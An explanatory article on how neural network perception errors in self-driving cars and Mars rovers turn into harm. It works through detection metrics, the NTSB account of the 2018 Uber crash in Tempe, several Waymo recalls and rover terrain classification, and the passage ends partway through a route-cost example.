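# Neural network errors in self-driving cars and deep space exploration: how possible harm sets the required reliability

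## What makes a neural network error costly in a car or a spacecraft

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written rules. To train one to recognise cyclists, developers collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. Self-driving cars rely on such networks for perception, which turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the surroundings. In the usual modular design, other software uses that description to plan a path and control the brakes and steering. Engineers call the combined hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS) if it performs the entire driving task within stated conditions.

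Human planners have sketched Mars rovers' routes for 28 years. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made the first two drives on another world planned by an AI model, covering 210 and 246 metres. The model, from Anthropic's Claude family, planned the routes on Earth from orbital images and slope data. Engineers then ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything. They could have caught a bad waypoint before the rover moved, whereas a car acts on its perception without anyone reviewing it first.

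### What an object detector reports

The object detector is the network that matters most here. It takes in an image or a laser scan and lists the objects it detects, giving each a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers choose a confidence threshold, and the system treats only detections that score above it as real. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) describes this threshold as a configuration parameter. Changing it reduces one kind of error but increases another.

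In a hypothetical scene on a residential street at dusk, a self-driving car's detector gives confidence scores of 0.97 to a parked van, 0.93 to an approaching car, 0.81 to a cyclist ahead and 0.44 to a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out from behind the van. It also mistakes the shadow of a signpost for a second pedestrian, with a score of 0.47. A threshold of 0.5 removes both the shadow and the real pedestrian, while a threshold of 0.4 keeps both. No threshold can keep the pedestrian and remove the shadow, because the shadow scores higher.

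Two standard measures express the trade. Precision is the share of reported objects that exist, and recall is the share of existing objects that the detector reports:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

where TP counts correct detections, FP reported objects that are not there, and FN real objects that go unreported. At a threshold of 0.5 the street scene gives a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/4. At 0.4 it gives 4/5 and 4/4. Neither number carries any information about which object went missing. Losing the parked van would have cost exactly as much recall as losing the pedestrian.

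### Four errors on one street

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector misses the pedestrian. A miss, or false negative, is a real object that the detector does not report. The planning software receives a description of a street with nobody stepping into it, which gives no reason to brake. Misses are also hard to catch. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) uses a detector's internal activity to estimate how likely each reported box is to be wrong, but has to count misses separately because a missed object has no box to examine.

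With the threshold at 0.4, the shadow becomes a false alarm, or false positive, and the car may brake unnecessarily. For this reason, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure a false alarm by the speed the car loses and a miss by the hardest braking the car would need to avoid the unseen object. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that a false alarm among a crowd of real pedestrians disrupts driving less than one unrelated to any crowd.

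A misclassification occurs when the network detects an object but assigns it the wrong class. If it labels a cyclist "pedestrian", the car may assume walking pace and mispredict the cyclist's next position. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a pedestrian is mistaken for a stationary object. Labels can also change from moment to moment. According to an account quoted in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle.

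The remaining error is a wrong position. The detector may label the pedestrian correctly but place her four metres too far away. A car at 50 km/h covers four metres in about 0.3 seconds, so the error leaves that much less time to brake.

Testers need a rule for deciding which error they are looking at, and the common one uses intersection over union (IoU): the area that the reported box and the true box share, divided by the area that they cover together. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolbox for sorting detection errors, count a misclassification when a box overlaps an object of another class with an IoU of at least 0.5. A box of the right class with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 has the wrong position. Below 0.1 against every real object, the box is a false alarm on background. Misses are whatever real objects remain undetected once the wrong classes and positions are accounted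 for. (The toolbox has two more bins, for boxes wrong in both class and position and for duplicates.)

These cut-offs are scoring conventions only loosely suited to driving. If a correct box shifts sideways by half its width, the IoU drops to one third and the box counts as an error, although for a pedestrian half a metre wide the shift is 25 centimetres. A box can also fit a person perfectly in the image while the distance estimate is off by metres. Ceccarelli and Montecchi instead match objects by the distance between box centres. Miss rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable, because in ordinary counting a pedestrian with the wrong label can count as both a false positive and a false negative.

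### From fault to harm

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the cause of a problem, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the event in which the system stops delivering correct service. Many errors never cause a failure.

In the street scene, the fault might be a training set with too few people half hidden by vans. The detector fails when it misses the pedestrian. For the car as a whole, the miss is still only an error, and if the radar detects her and the car brakes, the car has not failed.

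A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a person who is not on its object list. Whether harm follows also depends on the situation, for instance on whether the person steps back. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the standard counts only physical injury or damage to persons as harm. By that definition, the destruction of an uncrewed Mars lander would not be harm and would raise no safety question. Spaceflight therefore needs a wider definition. NASA's *introduction to system safety* (2013) considers losses in general, including destroyed property and a lost mission, and only this broader sense of harm covers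 both cars and spacecraft.

### Reliability and safety

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can be safe without being reliable, as with a car that never leaves its garage and so provides no service.

The same network can make both harmless and harmful errors. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) tested a network trained to move a simulated robot to a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. Over 100,000 random scenarios, the robot succeeded in 90.35%, collided in 5.47%, and missed the goal without touching anything in 4.18%. These harmless failures happened when the obstacle moved very slowly, because the network had learned to wait for it to pass and time ran out. More than half of the failures were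 collisions, which the success rate alone would not show.

False alarms, like misses, can make a crash more likely. Koopman and Widen list phantom braking among the ways a car that avoids hitting things can still raise the crash risk for others. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) found that phantom objects significantly raised the odds of a collision, as misses did, in simulated crossings of an intersection without traffic lights. Ceccarelli and Montecchi lean towards treating misses as a threat to safety and false alarms as a threat only to reliability. In the simple model of *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), needless braking may leave a car "functionally useless, but never unsafe", but that claim applies only to the model's operating environment.

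Safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Communications of the ACM* that an accident can result from the way components interact even when every component works with perfect reliability. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings and can't be measured for a detector alone. A model of road driving in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives this some support. With the same probability of perception failure, safety suffered more on open road than at intersections when the car drove fast, and more at intersections when it drove slowly.

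### The road and deep space compared

If surroundings matter this much, a car and a spacecraft need separate treatment even where they run similar networks. Distance alone changes the problem. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, and radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres per second:

225,000,000 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 750 s ≈ 12.5 minutes

Because signals must travel both ways, an operator's immediate response reaches the rover about 25 minutes after a problem arises. A car's perception system has far less time. *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (Rech, 2022) gives a requirement of at least 40 images per second, or 25 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h moves about 35 centimetres.

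| | Self-driving car | Uncrewed Mars rover or lander |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what an error can harm | Passengers, pedestrians, other road users | The craft and its mission |
| Time available to react | Fractions of a second to a few seconds | Often hours for a halted rover; seconds for a lander near the ground |
| Can a human intervene? | A driver can, if there is one; remote staff may help a stopped robotaxi | Only after the signal delay, so never in real time |
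| Is stopping safe? | Often, but not in every place | Usually for a rover; impossible for a lander in descent |
| Is repair possible? | Yes, in a workshop, by recall or by software update | Software changes by radio; no hands-on repair |
| Copies running the same software | Often a whole fleet | Usually one craft |

Self-driving cars and spacecraft both rely on being able to stop. An ADS that cannot continue safely tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. A spacecraft can enter safe mode, in which it ceases non-essential activity and waits for instructions from Earth. Stopping on level ground mostly just delays a rover, but a robotaxi that stops on a city street to avoid a crash is an obstacle and can hold up a fire engine. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's emergency responders logged at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that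 the fire department later raised to 74. None definitively led to an injury.

Rech suggests that a reliable self-driving vehicle may be easier to design for space than for the road, because a longer reaction time allows it to repeat a computation and compare the results. This seems right for a rover, but a lander in its last seconds of descent has as little time to react as a car and, unlike a car, cannot stop.

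A rare error is likely to appear sooner when more vehicles run the same neural network. If a flaw shows up once in a million hours of operation, a single rover running continuously would take about 114 years to reach that total, while a fleet of 5,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take 20 days. Shared systems can also stop many cars at once. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that came to a standstill in San Francisco, which they say was attributed to a concert overloading the mobile phone network.

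### Where the errors come from

A neural network can make wrong detections because it learned imperfectly or, even if it learned well, because a hardware fault corrupts its computation, for example when a radiation particle flips a stored bit. Rech's group studies hardware faults and separates tolerable errors, which leave the detection good enough, from critical ones, which cause a missed object or a false alarm. In Rech's example, a shift of a few millimetres in an object's position matters less than detecting a non-existent elephant in front of the car.

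If a pedestrian is missing from the network's output, the planning software cannot determine from that alone whether the cause was a badly learned pattern or a flipped bit. The difference matters greatly to engineers because a badly learned pattern is in every copy of the network and will tend to cause the same mistake in similar scenes, while a flipped bit usually affects one machine briefly. The car industry's standards divide hazards in roughly the same way. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 adds hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the system's requirements were incomplete or its technical abilities fell short.

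Imperfect learning is the harder of the two for conventional software methods, which check a program against a written requirement. No written requirement defines "pedestrian" in a way that lets a tester check a network's millions of parameters against it. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) calls perception components generally underspecified and concludes that only samples, in practice sets of labelled driving data, can serve as requirements. Exhaustive testing cannot make up for the missing written requirement because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, most networks have too many possible inputs to try them all.

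In the hundreds of software-related accidents Leveson has examined, she found none in which programmers had wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe; the problem was in the requirements. This is her own reading of her cases, not a published count, but if the same is true of neural networks, the weak point is the data. Koopman and Widen describe how a network trained on too few examples of people in yellow clothing may not recognise someone in yellow as a construction worker directing traffic, or even as a person. A test set collected in the same way would probably have the same gap, so the network would pass the test.

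## How a detection error becomes a collision

When a network fails to recognise a person in yellow clothing, its output still goes through several more stages of software before the car brakes or steers, and those stages may correct the error or make it worse. Engineers usually divide the full process into sensing, detection, tracking, path prediction, motion planning and braking.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, traced one such chain after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers both the design of Uber's software and what the software did in the last ten seconds before the crash. Uber was still developing the software and changed parts of it afterward, but it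 had the usual stages.

### From the sensors to the brakes

A car can react only to what its sensors pick up. Uber's test car, a modified Volvo XC90, carried a lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars that reached up to 180 metres, and eleven cameras. If a parked van hides a child from all these sensors, the data contain no trace of the child. Later software can at most allow for the possibility that somebody is there.

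If the detector misses an object, every later stage works from a picture of the street that doesn't include it. A wrong label causes harm later, when the software uses it to choose assumptions about how the object will behave.

Tracking matches detections across images, so that the software treats a box in the current image and a box from a tenth of a second ago as the same cyclist. It then calculates her speed and direction from the two positions. If she has moved 15 centimetres sideways in that time, her sideways speed is 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace. A good tracker compensates for brief detection errors. If the detector misses the cyclist in one image, the tracker can estimate her position from her last known speed and direction until the detector finds her again.

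Tracking can also magnify an error. Suppose the detector places a standing pedestrian 15 centimetres too far from the road in one image and gets her position right in the next. From those two images alone, she would appear to be walking towards the traffic. Trackers therefore usually combine many measurements to estimate speed. But if the software treats an object it has already been tracking as a new one, it has only one position and can't calculate a speed.

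Path prediction extends each track a few seconds into the future. Uber's software did this partly by giving objects goals based on their labels. It generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it could give a bicycle the same goal. An object labelled "other", meaning unknown, had no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could use their observed speed to predict a crossing if it had continuously labelled them as pedestrians.

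The motion planner compares the car's intended path with the predicted paths of everything else, and slows or steers if they meet. Its information about the road normally comes only from perception and prediction, so a wrong prediction can lead it to choose a route that would be sensible in a different situation. The planner also has to rank dangers and traffic rules against one another, so it can choose badly even when perception is right.

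Any delay before the brakes act leaves the car less distance in which to stop. The Uber car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) when its software first recognised an emergency. At that speed, a car covers 1.9 metres in a tenth of a second.

### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car was travelling at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road at 9:58 p.m. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead of it, coming from the central median at a place without a crosswalk. The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

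| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Distance left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | 110 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still | 100 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | 80 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the lane to the left | 72 to 50 m | 2.8 to 4.0 m/s² |
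| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | 49 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | 47 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path | 27 m | about 7 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 23 m at most | about 8 m/s² |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | under 4 m | over 40 m/s² |

The times, labels and predictions come from the NTSB's timeline. The distances are approximate, calculated from the car's recorded speeds and the one distance the timeline gives, 243 feet (74 metres) at 3.9 seconds. The last column gives the steady deceleration that would have stopped the car within the distance left. For the first two seconds, this was roughly how hard a driver brakes for a red light.

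The software detected her from 5.6 seconds before impact onwards, but it kept misclassifying her and never settled on a label. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* quotes an account that shortens the sequence to unknown object, vehicle, bicycle, which leaves out the radar's first label and the switching back and forth between labels. The NTSB attributes the failure to label her a pedestrian to the system's design, which made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

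The wrong labels alone need not have been fatal. When an object's label changed, Uber's software stopped using the object's tracking history to predict its path. After most switches, the software had only one position for the object and no speed, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would continue along the lane it was in. Both predictions placed the pedestrian outside the car's path.

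A much simpler method, which ignored her label and extended her past positions in a straight line, would probably have worked better. She covered roughly 9 metres in those 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second, based on the lane widths in NTSB's description of the road. At that speed, the straight-line method would have predicted, seconds before the collision, that she would enter the car's lane.

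At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software registered an object partly in the lane. It again labeled the object "other" and so predicted no path for it, and the planner worked out a route around the object's right side. The pedestrian was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later that route was no longer possible.

The system lost the object's history because the classifier kept changing the object's label and the tracker discarded the history when the label changed. Fixing either problem would have preserved the history. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes, a fix that does not require a more accurate detector.

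### What the brakes could still do

The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. A car braking from a speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². The Tempe police determined that this car could brake at an average of 0.92 *g*, or about 9 m/s², on this road.

at Uber's limit: 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 m

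at 0.92 *g*: 19.3² ÷ (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 m

distance left: at most 19.3 × 1.2 ≈ 23 m

The distance left is an upper bound because the car was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn. Braking within Uber's limit could no longer stop it in time. The hardest braking the road allowed could have stopped it about two metres short of her, but this calculation ignores the time brakes take to build up force, which would probably have used up the two metres. At first detection the car had about 110 metres, around four times what it needed even at 7 m/s².

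Braking would have been worthwhile even without a full stop. Decelerating at the full 7 m/s² from that moment would have lowered the impact speed to about 16 mph. Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³, so the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². With that limit, the car would have hit her at about 34 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph.

The software did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to wait. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of braking or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. In an emergency, the ADS held back the brakes for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or while the human operator took over. Uber called this action suppression. The ADS did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced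 the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

If an obstacle stays in the car's path, waiting increases the braking needed. After the one-second delay, the software braked to its limit of 7 m/s² only if that was enough to avoid the collision. Unless the danger went away or the operator stepped in, an emergency that already needed more than 7 m/s² before the delay would need much more after it, so the software would not brake hard. In Tempe, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 23 metres during the delay. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, the ADS sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually.

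Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved the pedestrian, but Uber's test cars switched it off whenever the ADS was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

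The simulation assumed ideal sensors and came from the manufacturer, so it is best read as an upper estimate. Volvo's system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. In the variations without a collision, slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to walk clear, so even slight braking can prevent a crash if the person in front is moving out of the way.

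### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, rather than the software itself, as the probable cause. It attributed this failure to her personal phone, which visually distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone.

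The operator last looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact, almost exactly the period in which the ADS was relabelling the pedestrian. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The death had causes beyond one person's inattention. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. People who watch a machine perform well for long periods tend to stop watching closely. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of this automation complacency, and found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk or developed effective measures against it.

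Several of Uber's decisions made the operator's attention more important. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely reviewed operators' behavior, although it could. It had also turned off Volvo's automatic braking without replacing all its functions. The NTSB attributes the poor oversight and inadequate risk assessment to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists two other contributing factors: the impaired pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, and the Arizona Department of Transportation did not oversee testing sufficiently.

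Uber's software handed control to the operator in the situations where it was least able to help. This design might be defensible in an experimental car if the company makes sure that somebody is watching, but Uber had not. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving and allowed its own automated driving system to brake as hard as possible even when a collision was unavoidable.

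### Failures at other points in the chain

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides a wider range of examples, from cars that carry passengers with no human driver. When Waymo recalls its software, it files a description of the defect with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The explanations below are Waymo's own. They are brief and do not distinguish neural networks from conventional code, but they indicate which part of the chain went wrong.

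In May 2024 an empty Waymo car was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix when it drove into a wooden utility pole at low speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions for such a collision:

- The pole is within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map shows no hard road edge between the pole and the surface for driving.
- The perception system has given the pole a low "damage score".
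- The pole is in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would make the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score in the filing, but the name suggests an estimate of how much damage a collision with the object would do. If so, the car detected the pole but misjudged its importance. Precision and recall would not reflect such an error because they count only whether an object was reported. The map might have compensated for the error, and as a remedy Waymo changed both the software and the map in all 672 affected vehicles.

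NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains and gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury. According to Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the collisions happened because of the way the automated driving system (ADS) detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". That wording doesn't specify whether perception or planning was at fault, and it may have been perception in some collisions and planning in others. Waymo says software it released in November 2024 made such collisions much less likely.

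The floodwater recall shows more clearly where the failure occurred. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Since the car had detected the hazard, the failure must lie in how the later software responded. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that entering such water can cause a loss of control.

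That same day, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. The new limits kept cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Narrowing the ODD reduces how often the cars encounter flooded roads but doesn't improve how they handle them. In its May 2026 filing, Waymo said that it was still developing a final remedy.

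Errors in recognition or planning can send a self-driving car into a freeway construction zone. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in the May events the automated driving system may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

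If a car does not recognise a closed lane, the lane may look like free space, and a planner trying to avoid another hazard will tend to use it. The two causes in Waymo's statement could therefore reinforce each other. The remedy addresses both by improving recognition and changing the priorities. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which makes the car less dependent on a confident detection. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May events and began to resume it on 25 June.

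### Why one error recurs across a fleet

Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day because they ran the same ADS and encountered similar arrangements of cones. Human drivers also misread roadworks, but they differ in experience and attention, so one driver's mistake is little help in predicting what the next will do. In all five of these recalls, including the school-bus recall below, Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles covered had the defect.

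Rare situations turn up as a fleet drives more miles. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The agency knew of only that incident, from a media report. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's automated driving system was covering about two million miles a week, and similar incidents had probably already happened.

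The inference proved correct. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district wrote that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week. One car passed a stopped bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to prediction and planning. Waymo had designed its ADS to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had not caused the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off while the red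 lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

This resembles the accidents that Leveson describes, in which components interact badly without any of them breaking down. A rule for courtesy towards buses and a new prediction method together made a car drive past children. Testing only how accurately the method forecast movements might not have revealed the problem, because the danger depended on how the planner used the forecast.

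Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. The company sent a correction to the fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, in December. It linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. Shared software lets a company repair thousands of cars in under two weeks without workshop visits.

The violations continued, however. Five of Austin's 19 came after Waymo assured the district in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not have received the correction yet, but that can't explain the violations in the new year. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* puts the district's total at 24 by mid-January 2026.

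NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the January incidents in detail. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading students. The car then sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, and there were no crashes.

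In this case the car stopped correctly and sent the right question to a remote worker, who answered it wrongly. Remote assistance protects against uncertain perception only if the person answering sees enough and judges correctly. The account is preliminary, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published the account in March 2026. Still, it suggests why violations might continue after a software fix. A roadside observer couldn't tell a prediction error from a wrong remote answer, because in both cases the car stops and then passes the bus.

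In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether Waymo's recall remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. NHTSA also intends to determine what caused those later incidents, which could be a failed repair or separate faults that had the same result.

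Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is limited evidence that violations have fallen from 1.5 a week, because the period includes the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

### A child behind a parked SUV

On 23 January 2026, during morning drop-off, a Waymo car with no safety operator struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries.

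Waymo says that the SUV had hidden the child and that its car detected the child as soon as the child came into view. If that is right, the car had no earlier data about the child, and even a perfect detector could not have detected the child sooner. In Tempe, Uber's car had more than five seconds of sensor data about a pedestrian but interpreted them wrongly.

The remaining factor is how fast the car approaches the hidden area. Suppose a child appears six metres ahead and the car brakes immediately at 7 m/s², again ignoring brake build-up. The car stops in 3.2 metres from 15 mph and in 5.7 metres from 20 mph, just short of the child. From 25 mph it needs 8.9 metres, so it hits the child at about 14 mph.

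These distances are illustrative and do not reconstruct the collision, but they show why prompt detection does not prove that the car drove safely. NHTSA opened its investigation to determine whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time. The agency said it expected to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones, including whether they obey posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

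## What a perception error can cost a rover or a lander

Slowing down near a school gives a car's software more time to respond to a child, and a Mars rover has even more time because it always moves slowly. The Perseverance rover has a top speed of about 120 metres per hour, according to *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built and operates the rover. Its navigation software scans for obstacles up to 15 metres ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. At top speed, the rover takes seven and a half minutes to cover that distance, while a car at 50 km/h takes about a second.

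The rover can't injure anyone, but if it gets stuck, nobody can go and free it. An earlier NASA rover, Spirit, drove into soft sand in 2009 and never got out.

### Why a rover has to steer itself

Seven and a half minutes is too short to get help from Earth. At Mars's average distance, a question and its answer take about 25 minutes, and they can take longer. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* puts Mars 362 million kilometres away when Perseverance made its AI-planned drives in December 2025:

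2 × 362,000,000 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 2,415 s ≈ 40 minutes

A rover at top speed would cover 80 metres in that time. If it stopped and waited at every doubtful rock, it would get little driving done, so operators send a plan for a whole drive and see the results afterwards. NASA says operators usually place waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions, no more than 100 metres apart. Software called AutoNav steers the rover around obstacles between waypoints.

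This arrangement has made rovers much faster. Perseverance crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in roughly a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres, a record for one sol (a Martian day), and steered itself for 403 of them. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts the autonomous share of all its driving at over 90%. The paper's breakdown by driving mode shows that the rover drove only 75% of the distance in the mode where it avoids obstacles by itself, and 23% in a mode where it follows the path sent from Earth, so the higher figure presumably uses a broader meaning of "autonomous".

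None of this required a neural network. *AI4MARS* (Swan, Atha and colleagues, 2021) describes AutoNav's perception as purely classical machine vision. AutoNav compares pictures from two cameras to measure the shape of the ground. It also uses visual odometry, tracking recognisable points from one picture to the next to work out how far the rover has moved. Maimone and colleagues (2026) describe the same two methods.

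A map that shows only the ground's shape has a serious gap, because flat sand and flat rock look the same on it. Sand trapped the Spirit rover and nearly trapped Curiosity at Hidden Valley, and pointed rocks on hard ground punctured Curiosity's aluminium wheels. Human rover drivers consider the ground's material when they look at pictures of it, and neural networks might let a rover do the same on board.

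### From camera images to a route

The networks for this job perform semantic segmentation, which means they assign a class to every pixel of an image. Swan and colleagues use four classes (soil, bedrock, sand and big rock), which volunteers can learn to recognise from a short web tutorial. They count a rock as big if it is more than 30 centimetres high and at least 50 centimetres wide, because driving over anything taller than about 30 centimetres is risky.

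In *MAARS*, a JPL research project, Ono, Atha and colleagues (2020) built a complete system for planning routes from camera images and tested it on a rover on Earth. A network extracts features from the camera image, and a classifier called SPOC turns them into a map of terrain types. Another program converts that map into a cost map, which rates how undesirable it is to drive over each patch of ground. The navigation software then looks for the route with the lowest total. Using this system, the test rover drove itself about 500 metres, with SPOC running twice a second.

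An invented example shows how a wrong label changes the route. The rover's goal is 30 metres straight ahead, but the middle 10 metres cross a smooth patch. A detour over bedrock is 50 metres long. The penalty per metre is 1 for bedrock and 10 for sand.

| True ground in the patch | Label | Cost of straight route | Cost of detour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | Sand | 20 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 120 | 50 | Detour, rightly |
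| Sand | Bedrock | 30 × 1 = 30 | 50 | Drives onto the sand |
| Bedrock | Sand | 20 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 120 | 50 | Needless detour of 20 metres |
| Bedrock | Bedrock | 30 × 1 = 30 | 50 | Straight on, rightly |

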